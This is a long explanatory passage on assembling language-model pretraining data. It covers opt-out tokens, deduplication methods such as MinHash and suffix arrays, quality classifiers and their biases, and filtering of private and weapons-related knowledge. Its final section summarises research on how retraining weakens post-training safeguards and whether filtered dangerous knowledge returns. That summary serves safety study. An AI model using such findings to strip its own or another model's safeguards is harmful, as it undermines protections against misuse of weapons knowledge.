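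This is good evidence that small models can do without much of the disputed text. It is weaker evidence that using only permitted text doesn't hurt performance, because the corpus contained far more worked problems and instructions than an ordinary crawl, which helped on mathematics and code. The model trained on it still trailed on several tests of everyday common sense. One possible reason is that governments and scientists publish under open terms far more often than people writing casually about daily life, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. Some of the text was also permitted only in a loose sense. The corpus included some government pages on the basis of fair use, an exception in copyright law, and synthetic text from models with open licences, whose developers may have trained on text they had no permission to use.

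Permission becomes harder to trace when text is copied. Suppose someone explains on a forum how to bleed a radiator, and ten other sites copy the answer. If the forum then uses the token to refuse training, the refusal covers only the forum's own pages. The sites hosting the copies have expressed no preference, and none of them was entitled to give permission. The forum's owner may not have asked the writer either, and the writer might have been glad to help. The token records the decision of whoever controls the site, so it is a poor substitute for the writer's wishes.

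A newspaper that blocks every training crawler can still enter a corpus through other sites. Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity* describes a report that identified 21 vendors selling scraped publisher content to more than 70 companies. In Press Gazette's *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks*, the publisher coalition SPUR says AI companies must not use third parties to get round a publisher's restrictions. That is reasonable for a reseller's copy of the full article, but much less so for a blog post that quotes two paragraphs in order to disagree with them, because removing the post would also remove the blogger's own argument. Blocking is also most effective for the writing that is hardest to replace, because hundreds of sites will repeat a national newspaper's scoop, while a local paper's account of a planning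 meeting may exist nowhere else.

People who have never written online have the opposite problem. They may appear in the corpus, in a court report or a grandchild's post, but only as someone else's subject. The International Telecommunication Union (2025), in *Facts and Figures 2025*, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline. Robots.txt and the token cannot help include them, since both can only take text out. Ignoring every refusal would mostly restore large publishers, which were already among the best represented. Crawling more of the web also does little to include people who do not publish. Someone has to record and transcribe what they say, in their own languages and with their agreement.

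## Duplicates: when repeated text counts once

Web crawls contain many copies of the same text. Newspapers print the same agency reports, spammers post one advert on thousands of pages, and a crawler that returns to a page every few months saves it again each time. Because the training loss counts every occurrence, copying gives a passage extra weight. Developers therefore delete most copies before training, a step called deduplication.

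The share of near-copies grows with the size of the crawl. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) examined DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus of filtered web pages. Near-copies made up 33 percent of a small version of the corpus and 83 percent of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files.

### What counts as a duplicate

Two documents are exact duplicates if every character matches. They are near duplicates if they share most of their wording, like one article on two sites with different footers. A passage-level duplicate is text, such as a cookie notice, that recurs in otherwise different documents. Semantic duplicates have much the same content in different words, or the same template with different details, like a salary calculator with a separate page for each American state.

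Exact duplicates are the easiest to find. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code and different texts almost never share one, so a program can compare codes instead of documents. But changing a single comma changes the code, so this method misses near-duplicates, such as two copies of a web page that differ only in the date displayed.

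### How MinHash finds near-copies

To find near-copies, a developer needs a measure of similarity. For FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity s of documents A and B is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure is stricter than it looks, because changing one word alters five sequences. Replacing 28 well-separated words in an article of about 1,000 words lowers the similarity to roughly 860/1,140, or 0.75.

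Comparing every pair of documents is impractical, since 12.8 billion documents form about 80 billion billion pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, avoids this. A hash function gives each five-word sequence a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Each sequence in two documents' combined set is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the documents' minimums match only if that sequence is in both. The chance of a match is therefore s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short list of minimums, which is much quicker to compare than the text.

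Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions, split into 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight minimums matched in at least one group. This grouping is called banding. A given group matches with probability s⁸ and fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸. With b groups of r hashes, the chance of catching a pair is

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

At s = 0.75, a single group matches about 10 percent of the time, and at least one of 14 groups matches about 77 percent of the time. That chance rises to about 99 percent at s = 0.85 and falls to 5 percent at s = 0.5. The method therefore has a fairly sharp threshold, which a developer can move by changing the number or size of the groups.

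FineWeb's program then joined matching pairs into clusters and kept one document from each, chosen at random. If document A matches C and C matches B, all three go into the same cluster, even if A and B don't match. The Olmo 3 team instead checked the similarity of the pairs within each cluster and kept the most recently crawled document. Neither rule is based on who wrote the text first.

### How a suffix array finds repeated passages

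When the same cookie notice appears on a million different pages, developers use suffix arrays to find the repeated text and cut out only that part. Removing whole documents doesn't solve this problem, because the pages are otherwise different. Lowering the similarity threshold would catch more of them, but would also delete the original writing around the notice.

A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. For "to be or not to be", taken word by word, the sorted list is:

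- be
- be or not to be
- not to be
- or not to be
- to be
- to be or not to be

Passages that begin the same way end up next to each other, so a program can find every repetition by comparing neighbouring entries, without anyone deciding in advance where a repeated passage begins or ends. For example, the last two entries both begin with "to be", which shows that the phrase occurs twice.

Sorting an entire web corpus this way is expensive, so developers usually divide it into parts, called shards, and process each one separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, point out that the program then misses copies in different shards. They analysed a rule that deletes every copy of a passage that occurs more than once in a shard. If C copies fall at random into N shards, the expected fraction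 that survives is

(1 − 1/N)ᶜ⁻¹

With 100 shards, an average of 99 percent of the copies remain if a passage has two copies, and 37 percent remain if it has 100. If a passage has 1,000 copies, usually none remain, so the most repeated text isn't counted even once.

Wang and colleagues at Tencent proposed splitting documents at line and sentence breaks, hashing the pieces and counting them across the corpus. Their rule keeps more copies of short or rare pieces and fewer of long or very common ones. Models trained on the resulting data had better average scores than models trained using the other methods they tested. However, hashing misses a repeated passage that starts or ends in the middle of a piece.

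### From 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion

Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates from Olmo 3's web pages in three steps, after simple filters had discarded most of the crawl. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus that the Chinese company Meituan built from Common Crawl pages of roughly the same years. The table gives the number of documents in each corpus.

| Stage | Olmo 3's web pages | CuraWeb |
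|---|---|---|
| Before exact matching | 38.7 billion | 184.9 billion |
| After exact matching | 12.8 billion | 41.4 billion |
| Before near-duplicate matching | 12.8 billion | 23.3 billion |
| After near-duplicate matching | 9.8 billion | 8.0 billion |
| After passage removal | 9.7 billion | – |
| After semantic matching | – | 6.4 billion |

Exact copies account for most of the loss in both corpora, at 78 percent in CuraWeb and 67 percent in Olmo 3's. The figures are not directly comparable because Meituan removed exact copies before filtering for quality, while Olmo 3's developers did so afterwards, when much of the junk had gone.

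Olmo 3's last step shortened documents rather than removing them, so the number of documents barely changed. The program divided the corpus into 57 shards and searched each one separately for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 English words. It deleted the extra copies, along with short scraps of text between two repeated passages, which removed 14 percent of the text. Unlike the rule that Wang and colleagues analysed, it kept at least one copy of every repeated passage. A notice that appeared in all 57 shards could survive 57 times.

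CuraWeb's semantic step used a model that turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. Some of the clusters it found contained hundreds of thousands of pages with the same template. The step also carries a much greater risk of deleting original documents. Even among pairs with a similarity between 0.99 and 1, 37.5 percent were not real duplicates, according to labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team therefore deleted a document only if several matches together indicated that it was a duplicate, which reduced the error rate in that range to 28 percent.

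Models trained without the semantic step did worse, so it seems to have been worthwhile overall. But the share of science and technology documents fell from 25.1 to 19.5 percent during this step. Perhaps many of the deleted pages were unit converters or similar pages, but specialist articles also share a lot of vocabulary, so some may have been mistaken for copies.

### When removing copies makes a corpus worse

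Katherine Lee and colleagues made an influential case for deduplication in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022). They used suffix arrays to delete long repeated passages. According to Wang and colleagues, this made training more efficient and reduced memorisation, so the models recited less of their training text word for word. Both effects follow from how the loss works, because each further copy uses computing power on text that the model can already predict fairly well and brings the model closer to reproducing it exactly.

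Removing more duplicates does not always make a model much better. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb's 96 Common Crawl snapshots, each a separate crawl of the web, starting with the newest and working backwards. They deleted any document that had a near-copy in a later snapshot, which removed up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of the result did hardly better than one trained with no deduplication.

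To find out why, the team trained one model on the tenth of a 2013 snapshot that had survived and another on text that the process had deleted. The deleted text produced the better model. The surviving text contained more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

The corpus still had a copy of each good page from a later snapshot, but those pages had lost their extra weight. Suppose 50 snapshots contain the same useful guide to pruning roses, while a page of spam appears once and then goes offline. Before deduplication the guide outweighs the spam by 50 to 1, and afterwards they count equally. Removing everything that reappeared later leaves an old snapshot with mostly pages that nobody kept online.

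Penedo and colleagues then removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between them. This left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. They suspect that deduplication helps mostly by removing copies from clusters of hundreds of thousands, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

Later developers have drawn different conclusions from this result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, still deduplicated most of their data globally, reasoning that a corpus of 22 trillion tokens could tolerate losing some good text. They also defined near-copies much more narrowly, using sequences of 24 units and aiming at a similarity of 0.9. If the units are words, two changes to a 1,000-word article would nearly be enough for it to no longer count as a near-copy. *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb, also removed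 copies across all snapshots, separately for each language, but its team recorded how many documents each cluster had contained so that it could later repeat some of them on purpose.

### Do people copy better text?

The FineWeb result suggests that text with many copies tends to be better than text with few. Fang and colleagues tested this more directly. They used several methods to select 138 billion tokens from the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

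| How they chose the documents | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or dropped each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Removed all duplicates, then sampled | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sampled at random from the full corpus | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Kept only documents with at least seven copies, one copy of each | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Random guessing scores about 25 on MMLU. Keeping whole groups of copies was clearly the worst choice, so repetition itself did harm. The selections in the two middle rows both contained few duplicates, because the sample was less than 4 percent of the corpus. But in the random sample, an article with ten copies had ten chances to be included, and the model trained on it did better. Keeping only much-copied documents also worked well, even though it discarded more than 96 percent of the corpus.

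This is good evidence that copying carries some information about quality, but the effect may be modest. The corpus had already passed a strict quality filter, which had presumably removed most of the spam that people copy in bulk. A different program for removing duplicates raised the second row's average from 41.7 to 43.6, close to the random sample's 44.4. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the random sample led by only 55.0 to 53.3. The CuraWeb figures are slight further evidence that copying is linked to quality. Li and colleagues scored the corpus at each stage, and its average quality fell from 0.313 to 0.300 when they removed near-copies.

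Ettinger and colleagues call the number of copies a weak signal of quality. They chose to discard it, removing duplicates aggressively and later repeating the documents that a classifier rated highly. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on another fully open model, instead describes storing the number with each document so that anyone can restore the web's natural proportions. The software company Salesforce also uses the number, as one quality signal among many, for its xGen-small models. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) adds that a developer who keeps a single version of a document and then repeats it loses the varied wording of the other versions.

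### What a copy means

A text may be repeated because someone thought it worth passing on, because it was syndicated (republished under a contract), because it is spam, or because the same page was crawled twice. These give very different reasons for counting a text more than once, and matching hashes don't show which one applies. In samples of repeated text, Wang and colleagues found that the most common pieces were mostly menus, adverts, and copyright and licence notices. Pieces with only a few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and successive versions of a document.

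Thousands of people have used a proverb such as "a stitch in time saves nine," mostly without copying from any particular page, and each of them chose it to make a point. It is far shorter than Olmo 3's 500-byte minimum, so every use stays in the data and the model learns that the saying is common. But if 50 sites have copied a web page's list of 300 proverbs, MinHash will probably find the copies, and keeping only one loses little.

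The MIT software licence runs to about 1,000 characters, and every programmer who attaches it to a project is making a real legal decision. But a model learns nothing new about the licence from the millionth copy, so there is a strong case for deleting most copies. Some developers, however, use licence wording to decide which text they may use. MixtureVitae, for example, searched pages for it. Developers have to do this search before removing repeated passages, because the removal may delete the evidence of permission.

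News agency stories are harder to count. If 300 newspapers print the same report, 300 editors have judged it worth printing, which is some evidence of its importance. But the copies add almost no evidence of its accuracy, because they all depend on the same reporter, so they should count once when accuracy is being judged.

In practice, deduplication may leave in many edited copies of the same news report. If a newspaper cuts an 800-word report to its first 400 words, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.5, and FineWeb's settings would catch that pair only one time in twenty. Searching for repeated passages would find the shared paragraphs if both versions were in the same shard. Removing only those passages would also preserve any sentences that a local reporter had added, which are the part most worth keeping.

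Percy Shelley's sonnet "Ozymandias" has about 600 characters, just long enough for Olmo 3's passage step to remove. If a thousand web pages each quoted it in full and added their own commentary, MinHash would keep most of them because the commentary differs. The passage step could then delete the poem from nearly all of those pages, leaving the commentary without the text it discusses. It might miss copies with different punctuation, and it would keep a quotation of only the "king of kings" boast, which is too short to count as a duplicate.

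Here the copies are endorsements, since people quoted the poem because they admired it or thought it worth studying. Keeping one copy discards that judgement, while keeping them all makes the model more likely to recite the poem, which is harmless for Shelley but less so for a living poet. The number of copies alone can't show how valuable a text is, because a cookie notice has far more copies than any sonnet. Fang and colleagues got better results by combining the number of copies with a quality classifier's score. They ranked each document by whichever of the two placed it lower, so a document needed both many copies and a good score to rank highly. Taking one copy of each of the top documents gave 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU, better than any of the selections in the table.

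## Quality: how a filter decides which text is worth keeping

A corpus still contains plenty of junk after deduplication. Nobody could read billions of pages to remove it, so developers use programs called quality filters to score each document and determine whether to keep it. People still choose the rules and examples behind each filter, and they use the word "quality" for at least four different things.

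### Four meanings of quality

A text has clean form if it is complete, readable and free of clutter. It is true if its claims are correct. It has educational value if a learner would understand something better after reading it. It is useful for benchmark scores if models trained on it do better on the tests the developer has chosen.

A text can have one of these qualities without the others. A fluent article about a miracle cure has clean form but is false. A mechanic's misspelt forum post about a slipping clutch may be true and instructive. A railway timetable is clean and true but explains nothing. Usefulness for benchmarks is hard to judge by reading a text, because it depends on the tests and on the rest of the corpus. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that people's judgements of quality were only limited help in selecting good training data.

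None of the filters described below checks a page's claims against another source. If they favour true statements at all, they do so indirectly.

### Filtering by rule

Developers usually apply simple rules first because they are cheap to run. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents for Olmo 3 and applied these steps in order:

1. Remove pages from a list of spam and adult sites.
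2. Remove very short and very long documents.
3. Remove documents with too many symbols or too few letters.
4. Remove documents that repeat themselves heavily or contain common spam phrases.
5. Keep only documents in English.
6. Apply further rules to individual sentences.

This removed 84.6 percent of the documents and left 38.8 billion. Much of the removed text was not junk, since the fifth step removes well-written Portuguese essays as well as gibberish.

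Rules designed for ordinary prose can also discard good technical writing. One common rule requires about 80 percent of a document to be alphabetic. In the line "∫ 2x dx = x² + C", only half the characters are letters, so a page of worked calculus might fail. Li and colleagues at Meituan lowered this threshold to 26 percent for CuraWeb, loosened two other rules and dropped five more. They also exempted pages about mathematics, science and code from the rules. The usual rules would have kept 32.6 percent of their 39.1 billion documents, and the relaxed version kept 87.3 percent.

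Some of the extra text was poor, so the Meituan team used a model to rate each document's writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removed any that scored badly on one of these. That left 23.2 billion documents, nearly twice as many as the usual rules alone would have kept. Models trained on this larger collection did about as well as models trained on text filtered only by rules, so the method increased the supply of usable text without improving its quality.

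Filters can also keep more text by deleting bad lines instead of whole documents. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 530 million parameters trained on 10.6 billion tokens. Standard document rules reduced the available text from 42.4 billion to 23.4 billion tokens and raised the average benchmark score from 41.76 to 44.24. A version that mostly deleted lines kept 27.2 billion tokens and scored 45.45. This version also dropped C4's word blocklist, which removes an entire page if it contains a listed word.

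### How a classifier filter works

Rules can catch a garbled page, but they are much worse at recognising a pointless one. For that, developers train a classifier.

1. They choose positive examples, which represent the text they want, and negative examples, which are usually a random sample of web pages. For DCLM-Baseline, the corpus in *DataComp-LM*, there were about 400,000 examples, half of each kind.
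2. They train a small program to tell the two apart.
3. The program gives every document in the corpus a score between 0 and 1.
4. They set a cut-off and discard everything below it. DCLM-Baseline kept the top 10 percent.

A popular choice for the program is fastText, mainly because it is fast. Gowtham and colleagues needed 30 minutes to score 100 billion tokens with it, against more than 21 hours with a small neural language model. During training, fastText in effect gives each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, a fixed weight. If a is the average weight of all the words and pairs in a document, the score is

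score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

An average of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and an average of −4 gives about 0.018. The program has no information about how sentences fit together beyond which words are next to each other. Changing the year of the Moon landing from 1969 to 1996 in a long article would barely affect the score.

Developers use the classifier's scores to rank pages, so a pass means only that a page resembles the positive examples more than most other pages do. DCLM-Baseline's cut-off was about 0.018, so a page could rank in the top tenth of the web even if the classifier gave it less than a 2 percent chance of belonging with the positive examples.

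Olmo 3's developers ranked each web page only against others on the same topic, so they compared recipes with other recipes rather than with physics lectures. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. They later used the tiers to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat.

### The examples set the standard

Since the negative examples are mostly ordinary web pages, the choice of positive examples largely determines what counts as quality. Ettinger and colleagues used four collections of positive examples for Olmo 3.

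| Positive examples | Who wrote them |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5 | Mostly language models, answering questions and instructions |
| ELI5 | Reddit users, explaining things in simple terms |
| UltraChat | A language model, playing both the user and the assistant |
| WildChat | Chatbot users wrote the requests and a chatbot wrote the replies |

Only ELI5, short for "Explain Like I'm Five", consists of people explaining things to other people. A web page therefore scores well if its wording resembles a chatbot's answers, the requests people send to chatbots, or an explanation on Reddit. This gives a small group influence over which of everyone else's writing is kept. For DCLM-Baseline, which used OpenHermes-2.5 and high-scoring ELI5 posts, the group included the Reddit users who voted for those posts.

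In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues tested different positives by training models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. They changed only the positives and kept the top 10 percent of pages each time. The first column of scores is an average over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0, unlike on MMLU.

| Positive examples | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
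| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

A collection of answers is a better standard than an encyclopedia, at least for these tests, perhaps because many benchmarks also consist of questions and answers. In a longer training run, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7, when text that matched MMLU questions was removed from DCLM-Baseline, so the classifier did not succeed simply by finding pages that contained the test questions.

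The mixture in the second row is close to the standard OpenAI used for GPT-3 (2020). Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt OpenAI's filter and compared its scores with other measures of quality. They found no significant difference between the scores of about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news sources and 7,700 from unreliable ones. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction. A filter built this way mostly measures how closely a text's style and subject resemble those of the positive examples.

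### Testing filters by training models

People who defend a classifier usually argue that models trained on the text it selects do better. The best evidence comes from controlled experiments that change only the data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. The models averaged 27.5 over the 22 tasks without a classifier and 30.2 with the OpenHermes and ELI5 classifier. Models trained on the pages that other sites linked to most averaged only 26.1, so popularity among website owners was not a good substitute for the classifier.

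FineWeb-Edu measures educational value more directly. A language model rates a sample of web pages, and a classifier that needs less compute learns to reproduce its ratings. The table gives average scores from three comparisons. Each used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Parameters | Training tokens | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM | 7 billion | 280 billion | DCLM-Baseline 48.9, FineWeb-Edu 41.9 |
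| CuraWeb | 3 billion | 200 billion | CuraWeb 48.07, DCLM-Baseline 46.25, FineWeb-Edu 44.26 |
| FLUX | 3 billion | 60 billion | FLUX 51.92, DCLM 50.48, FineWeb 48.83 |

In every row, the winning corpus belongs to the team that ran the comparison. Each team could adjust its own corpus until it did well and had less reason to adjust its rivals', so this pattern is not evidence of cheating. The lead of one or two points for each 2026 corpus needs independent confirmation. DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu is more secure because Meituan found it too.

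The CuraWeb comparison also shows that a corpus can rate higher for educational value and still train a worse model. FineWeb-Edu scored 1.963 for educational value on the Meituan team's rating model, compared with 1.498 for CuraWeb, and was the highest of all the corpora they rated. Yet the model trained on FineWeb-Edu had the lowest average score of the five they tested, although it did best on one test of elementary science. On MMLU it scored only 28.02, compared with 47.16 for CuraWeb. Li and colleagues at Meituan attribute this to FineWeb-Edu's narrowness, since its three largest subjects made up 48.2 percent of the corpus, while CuraWeb's made up 26.5 percent. That is plausible, but the two corpora differ in many other ways.

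FLUX comes closest to defining quality as usefulness for benchmarks. Gowtham and colleagues took practice questions from the same nine benchmarks on which they later scored their models. They compared each question b with each web page d by meaning, much as CuraWeb's semantic deduplication compares documents, and gave the page a value

v(d) = the highest similarity between d and any b

The pages in the top 10 percent became the positive examples for training a classifier. FLUX kept a page if it passed either this classifier or a stricter version of the DCLM one, and the team chose the two cut-offs by comparing benchmark scores. They had also removed 243 documents that overlapped with the benchmarks, so the model's scores probably didn't come from memorised answers. Still, much of its gain may come from training on text that resembles the benchmarks. If so, the model did learn something, but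 its scores exaggerate how much it knows beyond what the benchmarks test.

### Whose writing scores badly

Gururangan and colleagues tested how the GPT-3 filter treated different writers by scoring 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and matching the schools to census data. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher.

Most of these effects were small. Doubling the value of local homes raised a school's average score by only 1 point out of 100, and so did a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. But the effects add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and another of the same size is in an entirely rural county where the figures are 20 percent and $100,000. The fitted formula puts the urban school about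 12 points higher. Still, the social factors explained only about 14 percent of the variation between schools.

Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points more than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by about 9. So a pupil who writes briefly about the school canteen is at a disadvantage against one who imitates a national newspaper, even if the canteen article is better reported.

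In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. They compared web text in White Mainstream English with text in African American Language, a variety of English whose grammar allows sentences such as "He be driving". Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so using formal writing as the standard does not always produce this gap.

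I think this result is weaker than the count of 13 suggests. The test's African American texts were those that a program had rated at least 80 percent likely to be in the dialect. When native speakers read texts from C4 that the same program had rated this highly, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a good filter should reject. The African American texts in the test were also shorter on average, and length alone can affect a score.

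The evidence against the C4 blocklist is older and more consistent. Dodge, Sap and colleagues found in 2021 that it disproportionately removed writing by and about minority groups. *Data Caricatures* reports that the blocklist removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those labelled as African American Language. The labels come from the same unreliable program, and some of the texts are rap lyrics, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a word list cannot distinguish abuse from a joke between friends. FLUX's results suggest that a developer can omit the blocklist, although its team changed several other rules at the same time.

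Selecting for educational value seems to have an even larger effect. The same program labelled about 0.03 percent of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb. That share is about 30 times smaller. Everyday conversation is rarely educational in any variety of English, so the filter probably removed most casual writing in other varieties too.

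Keeping more of this text would not automatically represent its speakers better. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to judge texts from C4 that contained features of the dialect. They judged that 51 percent were probably not written by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Recorded interviews contain more natural speech, and most of the 16 filters scored their transcripts above song lyrics and social media posts. But few such transcripts are online, so a more lenient filter would add little natural speech.

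There is less evidence about quality filters for languages other than English, and a strict filter can leave very little text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, a 2025 account of building an Arabic model, notes that large studies of classifier filters in Arabic are still rare. It also describes labelling raw web text as low quality because nobody had curated it, so writing on ordinary Arabic websites counts as low quality by default. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the researchers normally trained their test models on each token at most twice in a run of 103 billion tokens. After a filter had cut the Arabic text to its top 10 percent, they had to copy what remained ten times.

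### What a better score can justify

The experiments support only the claim that the pages a good classifier keeps are more useful on average, for the chosen tests, than the pages it drops. They do not show that every discarded page was useless. A developer who needs 138 billion tokens can discard nine pages out of ten, but one who needs several trillion may run out. With all near-copies removed, DCLM-Baseline has only about 1 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the number used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model.

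Average scores can also improve while a model gets worse for some people. Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks that guide these choices draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, and are unlikely to contain African American Language. A model could therefore get worse at understanding it without its scores falling. Li and colleagues acknowledge in *DataComp-LM* that they did not evaluate fairness or performance across languages.

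If a developer must be able to justify to each writer how it treats their contribution, rejecting a page of repeated keywords is easy to defend. It is harder to defend giving a pupil's accurate report a low score because it was about the canteen, while letting a fluent but false news story pass. The developer could answer that her article would not have improved the model, but an experiment that drops millions of pages at once cannot show the effect of any single page.

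A fairer experiment would add natural writing and speech from a neglected group and then test whether the model understood that group's requests. It would be a mistake to judge the model by whether it could imitate the group, because people may want a model to understand how they talk without wanting it to talk that way. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English.

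## Harm: removing or adding text to change what a model knows and how it behaves

A developer may delete a well-written page because of what a model would learn from it. The purpose may be to keep private facts or dangerous knowledge out of the model, or to change how it tends to behave. Removing text works fairly well against dangerous knowledge. Adding text seems to affect behavior more than removing it does, although a small amount of later training can undo the effect.

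### Private facts

The same fact can be harmless in one document and private in another. A conference paper gives its author's name and employer, and a bank statement may give the same details about its account holder. A program that searched for names next to employers would treat the two alike, so when Ettinger and colleagues prepared academic PDFs for Olmo 3, they asked whether each type of document was intended for the public.

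One language model read the first page of each PDF and looked for details that are sensitive on their own, such as government ID numbers and logins, or for medical, employment or similar information linked to a particular person. A smaller model read the first 5,000 characters and labelled the type of document. The team then removed documents that contained personal information and were of a type people do not normally publish, about 7.6 million of the 156 million PDFs (4.9 percent).

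Because the models read only the beginning of each document, a published thesis with patients' names in an appendix could get through. The rule also depends on what the publisher intended, which may not be what the people in the document would want. For example, a court publishes its judgments for everyone, including the names of witnesses who would rather not have testified.

Developers can also redact a document by blanking out the sensitive details and keeping the rest. A forum post about a dispute with a landlord is just as useful without the phone number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing and redacting personal data across a whole pretraining corpus. The model's developers also removed duplicates to reduce memorisation.

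### Dangerous knowledge

A filter for dangerous biology has to find a small amount of text among a great deal of legitimate science. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a filter could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model even if someone later retrained it. This matters especially for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the parameters once people have downloaded them.

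The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a word list to flag documents that contained at least two specialist terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of the midtraining documents. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged midtraining documents and cleared almost half, so the team removed only 5 percent of the midtraining documents.

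O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with public multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on subjects other than biology.

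In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained a small language model to score each document for harmfulness, then removed those above a cut-off. They replaced them with other documents so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number. Accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

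This effect is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the unfiltered model had so little dangerous knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues do not report how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell whether a stricter cut-off would have done more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, was the best at recognising harmful documents in a trial on synthetic text it had written itself. But when the team added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the filter slightly increased dangerous knowledge. The team suspects that the real documents were too different from the synthetic ones.

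### Whether the knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on relevant scientific text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Even retraining on Wikipedia articles weakened those safeguards, which mostly suppress knowledge that is still in the model, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

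The team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and that training for longer would cost little. Collecting suitable text may be harder than paying for the computing.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it. When a question came with a paper's abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented the models from using the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied documents. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, this ability could be an advantage, because the developer could give trusted researchers a restricted library for the model to use while keeping that information out of the model itself.

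O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors, and mixed the false versions into the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Several experiments in 2026 used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. By its estimate, a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters needed 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered one to reach the same level in medicine, and filtering worked better in larger models.

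Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training steps that raise the loss on medical text, the reverse of normal training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text the developer wanted to keep.

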